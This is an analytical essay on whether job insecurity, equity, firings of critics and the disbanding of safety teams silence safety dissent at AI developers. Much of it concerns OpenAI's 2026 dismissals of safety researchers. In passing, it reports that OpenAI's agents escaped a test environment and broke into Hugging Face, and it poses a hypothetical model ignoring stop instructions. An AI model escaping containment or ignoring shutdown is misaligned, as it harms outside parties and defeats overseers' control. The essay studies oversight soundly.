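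The reason for the cuts affects how much a worker should fear them. If Amazon is trimming management layers, a good engineer can take her skills to another company. If AI can do her work, other employers will also need fewer people like her, so her job becomes less secure and she has fewer places to go. The Center for AI Safety reports that the cuts fall most heavily on people early in their careers. Safety researchers are in a strong position only as long as AI doesn't reduce demand for them the way it is reducing demand for junior programmers.

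### Shares that a researcher would leave behind

AI developers typically grant staff shares that vest over several years, so even someone who could find another job immediately may lose a lot by leaving. Suppose a researcher received $8 million in shares when she joined a year ago, vesting evenly over four years. She would forfeit the $6 million still unvested if she left, but she would lose nothing overall if a rival offered her the same grant.

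Now suppose the share price has tripled since she joined. Her unvested shares are worth $18 million, and the rival's offer would give her $6 million over the same three years, so dismissal would cost her $12 million. If objecting carries a 2% risk of dismissal, her expected loss is $240,000. At the same risk, the support engineer, who earns $180,000 a year and would be out of work for ten months, has an expected loss of $3,000.

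The sought-after researcher can therefore have far more to lose in dollars. Losing $12 million may hurt someone who already has $20 million less than ten months without pay hurts someone with a mortgage, and a rival that wants her enough can make up for the lost shares. But the argument that fear silences staff can still apply to her even though she is easy to rehire.

Many of these researchers are already rich. OpenAI and Anthropic staff had sold $14 billion of shares by June 2026, before either company had listed (Wilson, 2026, *AI liquidity*). Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's employees at about $232 billion at the listing price, an average of $44 million each. That average includes at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more, so a typical employee probably has much less.

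The best-known case of a developer using shares to keep people quiet involved vested shares, which staff had already earned. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares that he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth.

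Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the provision. Within about a week, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares, released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual, and removed the terms from its standard exit papers. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI would let former staff sell as many shares as current staff in the sales it organised. Staff at an unlisted company can rarely sell their shares any other way, so OpenAI could have punished a critic by excluding her from these sales.

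The agreements restrained people who had already left, so they affected public criticism more directly than internal safety dissent. They could also have frightened current staff, but only those who knew about them, and many seem to have found out as they were leaving. Later that year, some employees filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. According to the Daily Herald, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements illegally stopped staff from warning regulators about safety risks, in some cases by requiring the company's consent.

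Some share terms have since become more favourable to staff. In December 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its rule that new employees had to stay six months before any of their shares vested. Fidji Simo, a senior executive, told staff that the change would let new people take risks without fear of dismissal before their first shares vested. This suggests OpenAI's managers thought unvested equity was making people cautious. The change helps only new employees, though, because someone who leaves after two years still loses their unvested shares.

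Anthropic's listing made its shares easier to sell, but in stages. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results, according to Fore. Unlike vesting, these limits, known as a lock-up, delay the sale of shares that someone already owns. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains that the first-day sales covered former employees as well as current ones. Someone who has left can therefore still sell vested shares, but would lose the unvested ones.

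As Anthropic's staff turn shares into cash, they should have less to fear from dismissal. Until they sell, however, their shares give them another reason to keep quiet. A 1% fall in the share price costs someone with $44 million of shares about $440,000. A researcher may expect her warning to delay a release and investors to react badly. A warning that prevented a disaster would protect the price, but if her only evidence is three odd runs out of forty, she would be risking an immediate loss for a doubtful benefit.

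Anthropic employees also receive a class of shares that carry votes on a few matters but have no financial value, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that can choose most of the board. This gives staff some collective influence, but it may not help a researcher whose dispute is with the founders.

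### A small field

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their research managers often know one another. A researcher who leaves one of them on bad terms may find that the others have already heard about it. When OpenAI publicly accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information, any rival thinking of hiring them had to decide whether to believe it. Rivals have their own secrets to protect, and might hesitate to hire someone with a reputation for leaking, even an undeserved one.

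The damage probably depends on how she objected. Few people outside the company would learn about a blunt email to the release manager, but future employers could easily find a public letter. If so, worry about reputation should discourage public criticism more than internal safety dissent, unless the internal argument ends in a public firing. A reputation for raising safety concerns can also help with some employers, as Leike's move suggests. Researchers who would be happy at only one or two companies are the most vulnerable to gossip.

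### Leaving instead of arguing

Rival offers could reduce dissent inside a company even if they make researchers bolder, because the boldest people can also leave most easily. In a hypothetical example, two labs each have five researchers who are inclined to object. At the first, rivals are hiring, so 80% of these researchers speak up when they see a problem, but 40% leave each year. At the second, jobs are scarce, so 50% speak up, but only 10% leave each year. If none of the replacements are inclined to object, after two years the first lab has about 1.4 researchers who would speak up and the second about 2.

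If the replacements are as inclined to object as the people they replaced, the first lab stays ahead, with four against 2.5. So the result depends a lot on whom a company hires after its critics leave. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026. This isn't evidence that he was a critic, but his successor's willingness to object matters more to internal dissent than how quickly Heidecke could find another job.

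Some job cuts may speed up this kind of loss. Companies including Microsoft, Oracle and Google have been offering buyouts, according to *Google Joins The Surge Of Tech Layoffs* (McIntyre, 2026). A buyout pays people to leave voluntarily, so it should appeal most to those who can easily find work elsewhere, the same people whom rival offers were supposed to make outspoken. Compulsory layoffs don't select for them. Wealth could have a similar effect to buyouts, since a researcher with enough money to risk her job by arguing with her managers also has enough to retire.

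Most critics who leave will probably stay in the industry, and may keep objecting at another company. But they are likely to choose employers they trust more on safety. If many do, objections will become rarest at the companies the critics thought were dangerous and most common at those whose managers were already most willing to listen.

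## The view that firing critics and disbanding teams matters more than layoffs

On a third view, layoffs weaken dissent less than two more direct actions, firing known critics and closing or reorganising the teams whose job is to object. A general layoff makes every job less safe, including the jobs of people who never complain, so it gives an employee a reason to keep quiet only if she thinks managers will pick critics first. Firing a known critic shows everyone else that they could lose their jobs for objecting.

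The support engineer from earlier had an expected loss of $3,000 from objecting, based on a 2% risk of dismissal and ten months out of work. A hiring slump that doubled the length of her job search would raise this to $6,000. But if the company fired a colleague soon after he objected, and she now put the risk at 10%, her expected loss would be $15,000. For the researcher with $12 million in unvested shares, the same increase in perceived risk would raise the expected loss from $240,000 to $1.2 million. These numbers are invented, but they show how a firing could frighten sought-after staff whom a slump would hardly affect.

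### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on AI safety or on making models follow human intentions, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) reports that they had also been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outsiders.

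In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let two outside groups examine its internal records for six days. They were METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation. He says the company told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. According to him, it didn't specify what he had said or when, and it put nothing in writing. He points out that talking to METR was his job.

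Balesni also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and with other companies to preserve people's ability to monitor AI models. He says that in his exit call, the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. Chan reports that, according to the three researchers, Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

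Wang says that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had needed the inbox for earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. Her account, as NPR reports it, explains why she could still open the inbox but leaves unclear whether she did so after she stopped needing it. Wang had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. Over a thousand staff at leading AI companies endorsed that idea in an open letter in July.

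On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They urged the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its own safety researchers and those elsewhere. They also wrote that OpenAI's statements about the firings had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

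OpenAI replied the next day that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that the researchers had broken the rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo that an unnamed research leader had sent to staff the day before the researchers went public. In it, the leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

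### What is established and what is disputed

Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired the three researchers, that it cited the handling of sensitive information as the reason, or that two of them had dealt with the outside investigators as part of their work. The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say the stated reasons were a pretext.

Some of the evidence has since come out in the press. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and saw that Signal was automatically deleting their conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

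Someone leaking secrets would be likely to use disappearing messages, but so would someone who prefers to keep conversations private. The messages also delete the evidence that could settle the matter. Architecture details could be a serious security risk, or they could be something an investigator of a break-in needs to know. So the three may have broken the rules, OpenAI may have wanted rid of them because they were awkward, or both.

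If the breach was real and OpenAI would have fired anyone for it, the firings weren't retaliation. But if other staff regularly did the same things and kept their jobs, the breach looks more like an excuse, even if it happened. Courts use a similar test in retaliation cases. Applying it here would require records of how OpenAI has treated other breaches, which only the company has.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a fireable offence. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and gave it until 13 November to answer.

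Balesni had worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. That hasn't happened. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four outside groups whose staff would work inside the company to assess its safety practices. Another, the safety lab Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months and may publicly explain the limits on its work, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

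The arrangement is still narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised outside evaluators in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it doesn't meet that commitment. A safety researcher told NPR that only two of the four groups seem to have permission to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, but an employee who fears her managers won't gain much from a conversation that her company has to know about first.

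### What colleagues could learn from the firings

The firings could silence other staff even if OpenAI acted properly, because those staff can't see the evidence either. Imagine a colleague who thought, before October, that there was a 10% chance that OpenAI punished critics. She guesses that a company that punishes critics would have a 20% chance of firing three safety researchers at once in a given year, and that a company that doesn't would have a 5% chance, because people do sometimes break confidentiality rules. After the firings, she should put the chance that OpenAI punishes critics at about 31%:

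(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.31

An innocent company could lower that figure by explaining exactly what the three did. But the details may be confidential, and companies have legal reasons to say little about people they have fired. Colleagues who get only a vague explanation have to guess.

Employees may draw a narrower lesson from the firings than "don't object", though. Everyone agrees that the stated reasons involved contact with outsiders or access to information, and nobody says that OpenAI fired the three for telling a manager that a model was unsafe. An OpenAI employee who drew the narrowest lesson would stop messaging friends at Redwood but keep sending blunt emails to her release manager. She might raise more concerns internally, since she would have nowhere else to take them.

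But safety staff often need outsiders to work out whether a concern is justified. The engineer with three odd test runs can't tell whether she has found a real fault. An outside evaluator who has tested similar models might know. If the engineer is afraid to ask, she has weaker evidence to bring to her manager, and in the accident-reporting model, people with weak evidence are the first to keep quiet.

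So far, the evidence of a chilling effect at OpenAI comes mainly from the three researchers, who have heard from former colleagues but also have a stake in the dispute. Nobody has published a survey of staff before and after the firings. It is plausible that some people are more careful now, but nobody knows how large the effect is or how much of it concerns internal safety dissent.

### Earlier dismissals

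Two earlier firings at OpenAI were similar in some ways. In 2024, The Information reported that the company had fired two researchers for alleged leaking. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on the superalignment team, which Jan Leike co-led, and Pavel Izmailov had also spent time on safety.

Aschenbrenner has since given his own account, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*. He says the leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback after removing what he considered sensitive. He also says he had earlier shared with board members a memo criticising the company's security, and that OpenAI told him this memo was a major reason he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

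His case bears more directly on internal safety dissent than the October firings do, because a memo to the board about poor security is a clear example of such dissent. If his account is right, he was fired rather than warned because of the memo, and anyone at OpenAI who knew this would have had a reason to hesitate before writing to the board.

In the other case, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive. She had opposed the company's plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said it fired her because she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to the US radio station KFGO. OpenAI also said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised, the *Journal* reported.

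This accusation has nothing to do with safety, and the fact that she was fired after objecting proves little. Someone in her job would probably oppose something in any given quarter, so almost any dismissal of a safety executive will come soon after an objection. Similarly, safety staff who work with outsiders have more chances to break confidentiality rules than colleagues who don't, so a company could apply those rules evenly and still fire a disproportionate number of its critics.

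Critics may also go quiet without anyone being fired. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told Fortune (2024) that staff faced a chilling effect when they tried to publish research on the risks of very capable AI. He linked it partly to the growing influence of the company's communications staff. OpenAI was hiring quickly at the time, so layoffs can't explain the effect.

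### Losing the people whose job is to object

Closing a safety team can reduce the number of concerns that reach managers even if no one is afraid. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 engineers at the same invented company form a safety team. In a given quarter, half of the team find something worrying and 90% of those report it, which makes nine concerns. Of the other 980 engineers, 4% find something worrying and half of those report it, which makes about 20.

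If the company closes the team and its members leave, it loses 2% of its engineers and nearly a third of its warnings. Laying off a tenth of the engineers at random would eliminate about three warnings. Fear would have to lower the share of the other 980 engineers who speak up from 50% to about 27% to eliminate as many warnings as closing the team.

This assumes that the team's members leave, but companies often reassign them. The table lists eight teams. The entries for 2022 and 2023 draw on reports at the time in the *Wall Street Journal*, *Wired*, Platformer and The Information.

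| Team | When it ended | What happened to its staff |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, responsible innovation | September 2022 | Meta expected most of about two dozen people to do similar work elsewhere in the company |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | November 2022 | Twitter laid off nearly all of them in a cut of about half its workforce |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | March 2023 | Microsoft laid off the last seven members during a cut of 10,000 jobs |
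| Meta, responsible AI | November 2023 | Most moved to teams building generative AI products |
| OpenAI, superalignment | May 2024 | Both leaders left, and the research division absorbed the rest |
| OpenAI, AGI readiness | October 2024 | Its leader left, and others moved to different teams |
| OpenAI, mission alignment | Early 2026 | All seven moved to other teams |
| OpenAI, preparedness | July 2026 (disputed) | OpenAI divided the work by subject, apparently without job losses |

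Of these cases, only Twitter and Microsoft were simply layoffs. In the others, the effect on dissent depends on what the staff did next and whether anyone was still responsible for raising objections.

### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the company described the change as streamlining before it listed its shares.

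OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI's ability to improve itself all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its story.

As Constantin notes, the two sides agree on who now does the work. They disagree about whether people in different teams still count as one team if their leaders report to the same head of safety. For dissent, it matters more whether someone still looks at all the evidence together and can object based on it. If Jain's office does that, the change may have done little to weaken dissent. If each leader judges only their own subject, a concern that spans several subjects may be nobody's responsibility.

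This can be a serious loss when each piece of evidence is weak. Suppose faulty testing software makes a model appear to ignore an instruction to stop in 2% of runs, and three teams each see this happen three times in forty runs. The software alone would produce three or more cases in forty runs about one time in 20, so each team could easily dismiss its result. But together the teams have seen nine cases in 120 runs, which the software alone would produce less than one time in a thousand. The warning is missed because nobody added up the results, even though no team is afraid or has withheld anything it considered important.

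### Mission alignment

OpenAI created its mission alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that very capable AI benefits all of humanity. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had transferred the team's seven members to other teams. Joshua Achiam, who led the team, told Platformer that its research was "wrapping up" (Tech Brew, 2026). He became "chief futurist" and has since reportedly left the company.

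This is weaker evidence for the view than the preparedness dispute. A team that promotes a mission doesn't necessarily test models or review releases, so its closure may have removed few objections. Seven people are also a small part of OpenAI's safety staff. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that about 200 people work on safety there, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). He also said other teams were doing some of the research that the superalignment and AGI readiness teams used to do.

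A headcount of safety staff doesn't measure how many of them can object to a release. Someone who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests works on safety but may have no say in whether the model launches. The departures of senior people matter more here because they had access to executives. OpenAI has lost several in 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems team, and Chloé Bakalar, reportedly its only dedicated ethicist, according to *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* in Tom's Guide.

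Reorganisations may cause some of these exits. Leike said disagreements over the superalignment team's resources and influence had pushed him to a "breaking point", The Information reported. A company that moves a whole safety team without firing anyone can still lose the members who didn't want to move.

### Moving safety staff into product teams

Companies that disband a central safety team often argue, with good reason, that safety staff are more useful inside the teams that build things. An embedded reviewer sees a feature early, when it is still easy to change. Engineers are more likely to mention an odd test result to someone at the next desk than to write to a department they have never dealt with. A central team can also end up filing warnings without acting on them. In the invented company, if the 20 safety staff spread out and each encouraged a few colleagues to report what they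 noticed, the number of warnings could rise.

The main argument against it is that a reviewer in a product team usually reports to someone whose targets depend on the launch and who may also write her performance review. She also has other work to do. If these constraints halved the number of problems that the 20 safety staff found, the company would lose four or five of its 29 warnings a quarter, and the embedded reviewers would have to win over enough colleagues to make up the loss.

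Moving staff out of a team can lead to its closure, as happened at Microsoft. The company's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them into product groups and left about seven, whom the company laid off five months later, Platformer reported. Microsoft kept a separate office that sets its rules for responsible AI, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across its products. Former members of the team argued that their job had been to turn those rules into product decisions.

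A safety team's authority matters as well as its existence. The House Democrats' letter, citing the *New York Times*, describes two OpenAI employees who warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Since the employees had already spoken up, a separate safety team would have helped only if it could have stopped the tests.

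### Where layoffs still matter

The view is most convincing for safety researchers at frontier developers. OpenAI kept hiring while it fired Aschenbrenner, Beiermeister and the three researchers and reorganised four of its safety teams, so if its safety staff have become more cautious, general layoffs are unlikely to be the main reason. The view is less convincing for engineers at Amazon or Meta, where many thousands of people have lost their jobs and firings of prominent safety critics are rare by comparison.

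Layoffs and firings also compound each other, because firing a critic makes objecting seem riskier to other employees, and a poor job market raises what they would lose if they were fired. When the support engineer's estimate of the risk rose from 2% to 10%, her expected loss rose by $12,000. If she could find a new job in two months instead of ten, the same increase in risk would add only $2,400. So a company that fires a critic during an industry-wide slump probably frightens more people than one that does so during a boom.

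A layoff can also hide a targeted dismissal. In the earlier example of a manager who must cut three people from a team of twelve, a random choice would include a known critic 25% of the time, so a single case is very weak evidence of the manager's motives. A pattern can be stronger evidence, because if a company cut a tenth of its staff at random, at least six members of a 20-person safety team would lose their jobs only about 1% of the time.

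Even that wouldn't prove the company was punishing dissent. It may have decided it needed fewer safety staff, or that software could do their work, as Meta did with much of its risk review. Either way, fewer people have the job of objecting. But if colleagues think the company chose those six people because they objected, the layoff will also discourage dissent among those who remain.

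## Whether job insecurity makes staff speak up less to managers

Most objections that staff raise with their managers leave no official record, so organisational psychologists survey employees about how worried they are about their jobs and how often they speak up. These surveys are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the natural experiments.

Studies disagree on whether job insecurity makes workers speak up less. Breevaart and colleagues cite one that found insecure workers spoke up less, one that found they spoke up more, and one that found no link. The studies used "voice" to mean different things. According to *Speaking up when feeling job insecure* (Schreurs, Guenter and colleagues, 2015), the study that found less voice asked workers whether they could affect decisions, the one that found more asked how inclined they were to use opportunities for voice, and the one that found no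 link looked at union activity. A worker whose job is at risk might well go to more union meetings but tell her boss less.

### Why a worried employee might say more

Job insecurity could make some people speak up more. If a manager has to cut three people from a team of twelve, a worker may try to prove her worth by suggesting improvements. This only makes sense if she thinks her performance affects whether she keeps her job, an assumption that *Job preservation efforts* states explicitly. If the company is closing her whole office, extra effort won't save her job.

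Research on people who survive layoffs gives this idea some support. In 1992, Joel Brockner and colleagues reported that survivors at a chain of shops worked hardest when they felt moderately insecure. People who feel safe have less reason to prove themselves, and people who expect to lose their jobs anyway may see no point in trying.

Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, link job insecurity with worse performance. They don't settle whether insecure staff raise fewer concerns, because, as Schreurs and colleagues note, working hard carries little risk, whereas speaking up takes courage.

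Some ways of speaking up are safer for employees than others. An engineer who suggests a faster way to run the tests looks useful, but she may look like an obstacle if she says that three odd results out of forty should delay the release. Surveys of employee voice mostly ask about suggestions, so they could miss a drop in objections, or even show a rise in speaking up while objections fall.

### Five weeks of diaries in Chile

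Breevaart and colleagues studied professionals who worked for various organisations in Chile and were taking a part-time MBA. Every Friday for five weeks, the students filled in a paper questionnaire at the university about their week at work. The analysis covers 354 questionnaires from the 97 students who completed at least three.

People rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four statements covered job insecurity, such as "This week, I worried about losing my job." Three covered voice, such as having suggested ideas for change out of concern for the organisation. Three covered silence, such as keeping ideas about inefficient policies from the boss.

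The researchers expected insecurity to work through people's psychological needs to feel free in their work, competent at it and connected to colleagues. When a job threat leaves these needs unmet, people may care less about the organisation or save their energy, and so speak up less. This differs from the accident-reporting model, in which a worker compares the benefit of a fix with the risk of dismissal. Here, she may speak up less because she is worn down, without making any such comparison.

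In the simplest test, being more worried in a given week was only very weakly linked to speaking up less. The correlation between insecurity and voice was −0.04, on a scale where 0 means no link and −1 means one always falls as the other rises. The correlation between insecurity and silence was 0.16. Neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The study's support for the theory comes from an indirect effect of insecurity through unmet needs. When insecurity was one standard deviation higher (about 0.9 points on the five-point scale), people's needs were 0.32 standard deviations less fulfilled. When needs were one standard deviation more fulfilled, voice was 0.56 standard deviations higher and silence 0.44 lower. Multiplying these links gives an indirect effect of −0.18 on voice and 0.14 on silence, or about 0.15 points less voice and 0.13 points more silence on the questionnaire.

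An indirect effect shows that both links in the chain exist and point the way the theory predicts, but not that insecure people speak up less overall, because insecurity may also affect voice in other ways. When Breevaart and colleagues allowed for this, the direct link between insecurity and voice was 0.14 in the opposite direction, just short of statistical significance, and neither indirect effect was still significant. If that direct link is real, perhaps because some worried people were trying to prove their worth, it would cancel most of the indirect effect. Breevaart and colleagues preferred the model without the extra links because adding them didn't significantly improve its fit. For safety, though, the overall effect matters most, since a manager who hears fewer concerns from demoralised staff and more from anxious ones may hear the same number in total.

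Bad moods may also explain part of the result. The model adjusted voice and silence for how depressed, anxious or tense people had felt that week, but it apparently did not adjust the link between insecurity and unmet needs. Judging by the published correlations, adjusting that link for mood would roughly halve it, along with the indirect effects.

It's also unclear how much of the pattern reflects changes from week to week. The researchers adjusted their margins of error because each person supplied several diaries, but they don't describe comparing each person's answers with her own average. Without that step, the results combine differences between the same person's calm and anxious weeks with differences between calm and anxious people. The differences between people might reflect only their temperaments or employers.

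In the lagged model, staff's job insecurity in one week predicted that their needs would be less fulfilled the next week, which in turn predicted that they would speak up less and stay silent more the week after. This makes it less likely that silence came first. But the model left out mood and how much people had spoken up before, so a few people who were worried and quiet throughout the five weeks could produce the same result.

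If the theory is right, a researcher with good job offers may still stop speaking up because she no longer feels that her judgement counts. The link between needs and voice was the strongest in the study.

### Staff at companies that had announced changes

The participants in Chile weren't very worried. Their average insecurity score was 1.8 out of 5, so most disagreed that their jobs were at risk. Schreurs and colleagues surveyed people who had more reason to worry. They contacted 800 members of LinkedIn groups at four large companies that had announced organisational changes in late 2013 and early 2014: a telecommunications company, a media company, a department store and an energy supplier. Of these, 135 completed the survey. Another 97 people whose employers were undergoing change joined through other groups and personal contacts. Most of the 232 worked in Britain or the United States.

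Schreurs and colleagues wanted to know whether personality explains the conflicting findings on job insecurity and speaking up. Some people react strongly to the threat of punishment and get upset when they think someone is angry with them, while others are driven by rewards and work hard to get what they want. The researchers predicted that insecurity would silence punishment-sensitive people most and make reward-driven people speak up more.

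Overall, insecure staff spoke up less. After adjusting for personality, gender, time in the job and how much their work group encouraged ideas, a one-standard-deviation rise in insecurity went with a 0.29 fall in speaking up. People who agree that they may soon lose their jobs would score about half a point lower, on a five-point scale, than people who disagree, on questions such as whether they frequently suggest improvements.

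Neither prediction about personality worked out as expected:

- Sensitivity to punishment made no difference to the link between insecurity and voice. The estimated interaction was 0.02, with a p-value of 0.83.
- Sensitivity to rewards weakened the link without reversing it. The fall in voice was 0.30 for people with low reward sensitivity, 0.24 for average people and 0.18 for those with high sensitivity.

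If insecure staff keep quiet because they fear punishment, those who fear it most should go quiet most readily. The survey did not find this, which is some evidence against the view that fear keeps staff silent. Schreurs and colleagues suggest that the threat of losing a job is strong enough to affect everyone. Or insecure people may be disheartened rather than frightened, as the diary study proposes. With 232 people, the survey could also easily have missed a modest difference between personality types.

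Like the diaries, this survey relied on self-reports, and people answered it only once. A statistical check suggested that part of the links may come from people's general style of answering. The direction of cause is also uncertain, and the bias could go either way. If outspoken people feel more exposed to dismissal, insecure people would look more vocal, which would hide some of the effect of insecurity. But a worker whose boss ignores her ideas might both stop offering them and conclude that she is dispensable, which would create a link even if insecurity had no effect.

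Schreurs and colleagues may have found a clear link, where the diary study found almost none, because their participants felt more insecure. The average on the four-question insecurity scale that both studies used was 2.8 in the companies facing change, a full point higher than in Chile. In the accident-reporting model, workers report everything until the risk of layoffs passes a certain level, so we would expect ordinary worries to have little effect and an announced reorganisation to have more. Timing could also explain the difference. Many people have nothing to raise in any one week, which makes the weekly results noisier, while a question about what someone "frequently" does averages over months.

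This is also the better comparison for engineers at companies making large cuts. A researcher whom several rivals want to hire is probably more like the MBA students.

### When everyone is worried

A layoff announcement usually worries a whole team at once, and shared worry may have a different effect from private worry. *Behavioral Reactions to Job Insecurity Climate Perceptions* (2023) measured employees' sense of a collective climate of insecurity, including both the fear of losing jobs and the fear of losing valued parts of them. Neither predicted how much people spoke up, although earlier research had linked individual insecurity with voice. This result doesn't support the suggested explanation that staff deliberately kept quiet in response to a shared worry, because deliberate silence should have shown up as less voice. Anger could have offset fear, since people who face a common threat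 also have allies. The study also measured only a considerate form of voice, so it may have missed blunter objections.

Unlike these studies, *Speaking up under constraints*, a 2026 study of young construction workers, specifically examined speaking up about danger. It looked for combinations of conditions that went with high or low safety voice, instead of estimating the average effect of each condition. Job insecurity often appeared in the combinations that went with low safety voice, along with the belief that speaking up would damage the worker's relationships or image. But some workers with both worries still raised safety concerns. They had control over their own work, political skill (a knack for handling colleagues and bosses), and high psychological safety (the belief that one can speak openly without harming one's status or career).

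This method can't show how much insecurity matters on its own, or whether it caused the silence. Still, the findings on construction workers are some evidence against the idea that insecurity inevitably silences people. If the same holds at AI developers, two companies that each cut a tenth of their staff could have very different amounts of dissent, depending on how managers had treated objections before. Consistent with this, Schreurs and colleagues found that voice was linked slightly more strongly with whether a work group encouraged ideas (0.32) than with insecurity.

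Psychological safety seems to matter more for whether employees withhold concerns (silence) than for how much they speak up (voice). In pooled data from 168 samples covering 63,134 employees, factors such as autonomy accounted for much of the explained variation in voice, while factors such as psychological safety accounted for much of the explained variation in silence. Giving engineers more freedom might therefore produce more suggestions without drawing out the concerns they are holding back.

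*The effect of job insecurity on knowledge hiding behavior* argues that job insecurity lowers psychological safety, which makes it harder for people to voice their opinions, but notes that research on this link is scarce. This gives some support to the view that firing critics matters more than layoffs, because firing a critic threatens psychological safety more directly than a layoff does.

### Surveys of AI workers

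The surveys above don't cover people who build AI. In October, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on a survey that does, by the British public relations firm Movchan Agency. In it, 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once.

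The survey question is much broader than the headline. It covers people who kept quiet about a sales demonstration that slightly exaggerated a product's accuracy, as well as people who kept quiet about a model they thought was dangerous. It also asks whether people have ever kept quiet, so it doesn't measure how often they do. Suppose each worker has had 16 concerns worth raising in a meeting, with a 10% chance of keeping quiet about each. Then 81% of workers would have stayed silent at least once and 49% more than once, which is close to the survey's figures, even though managers would have heard 90% of the concerns.

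A survey can measure how many concerns go unreported only if it asks about specific ones. For example, it could ask each person to recall the last problem that worried them and whether they told anyone who could act on it.

The 82% also depends heavily on whom the agency asked. People who feel they have been silenced are more likely to answer a survey about it. Staff at a start-up may also feel differently about raising a concern than staff at a company with thousands of employees and a safety department.

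Movchan, a public relations firm, has a commercial interest in the results. Its clients include AI start-ups, and striking results bring it press coverage. Mousicos also reports that many respondents would leave for a company with a more honest public position, and Movchan sells help with public positions.

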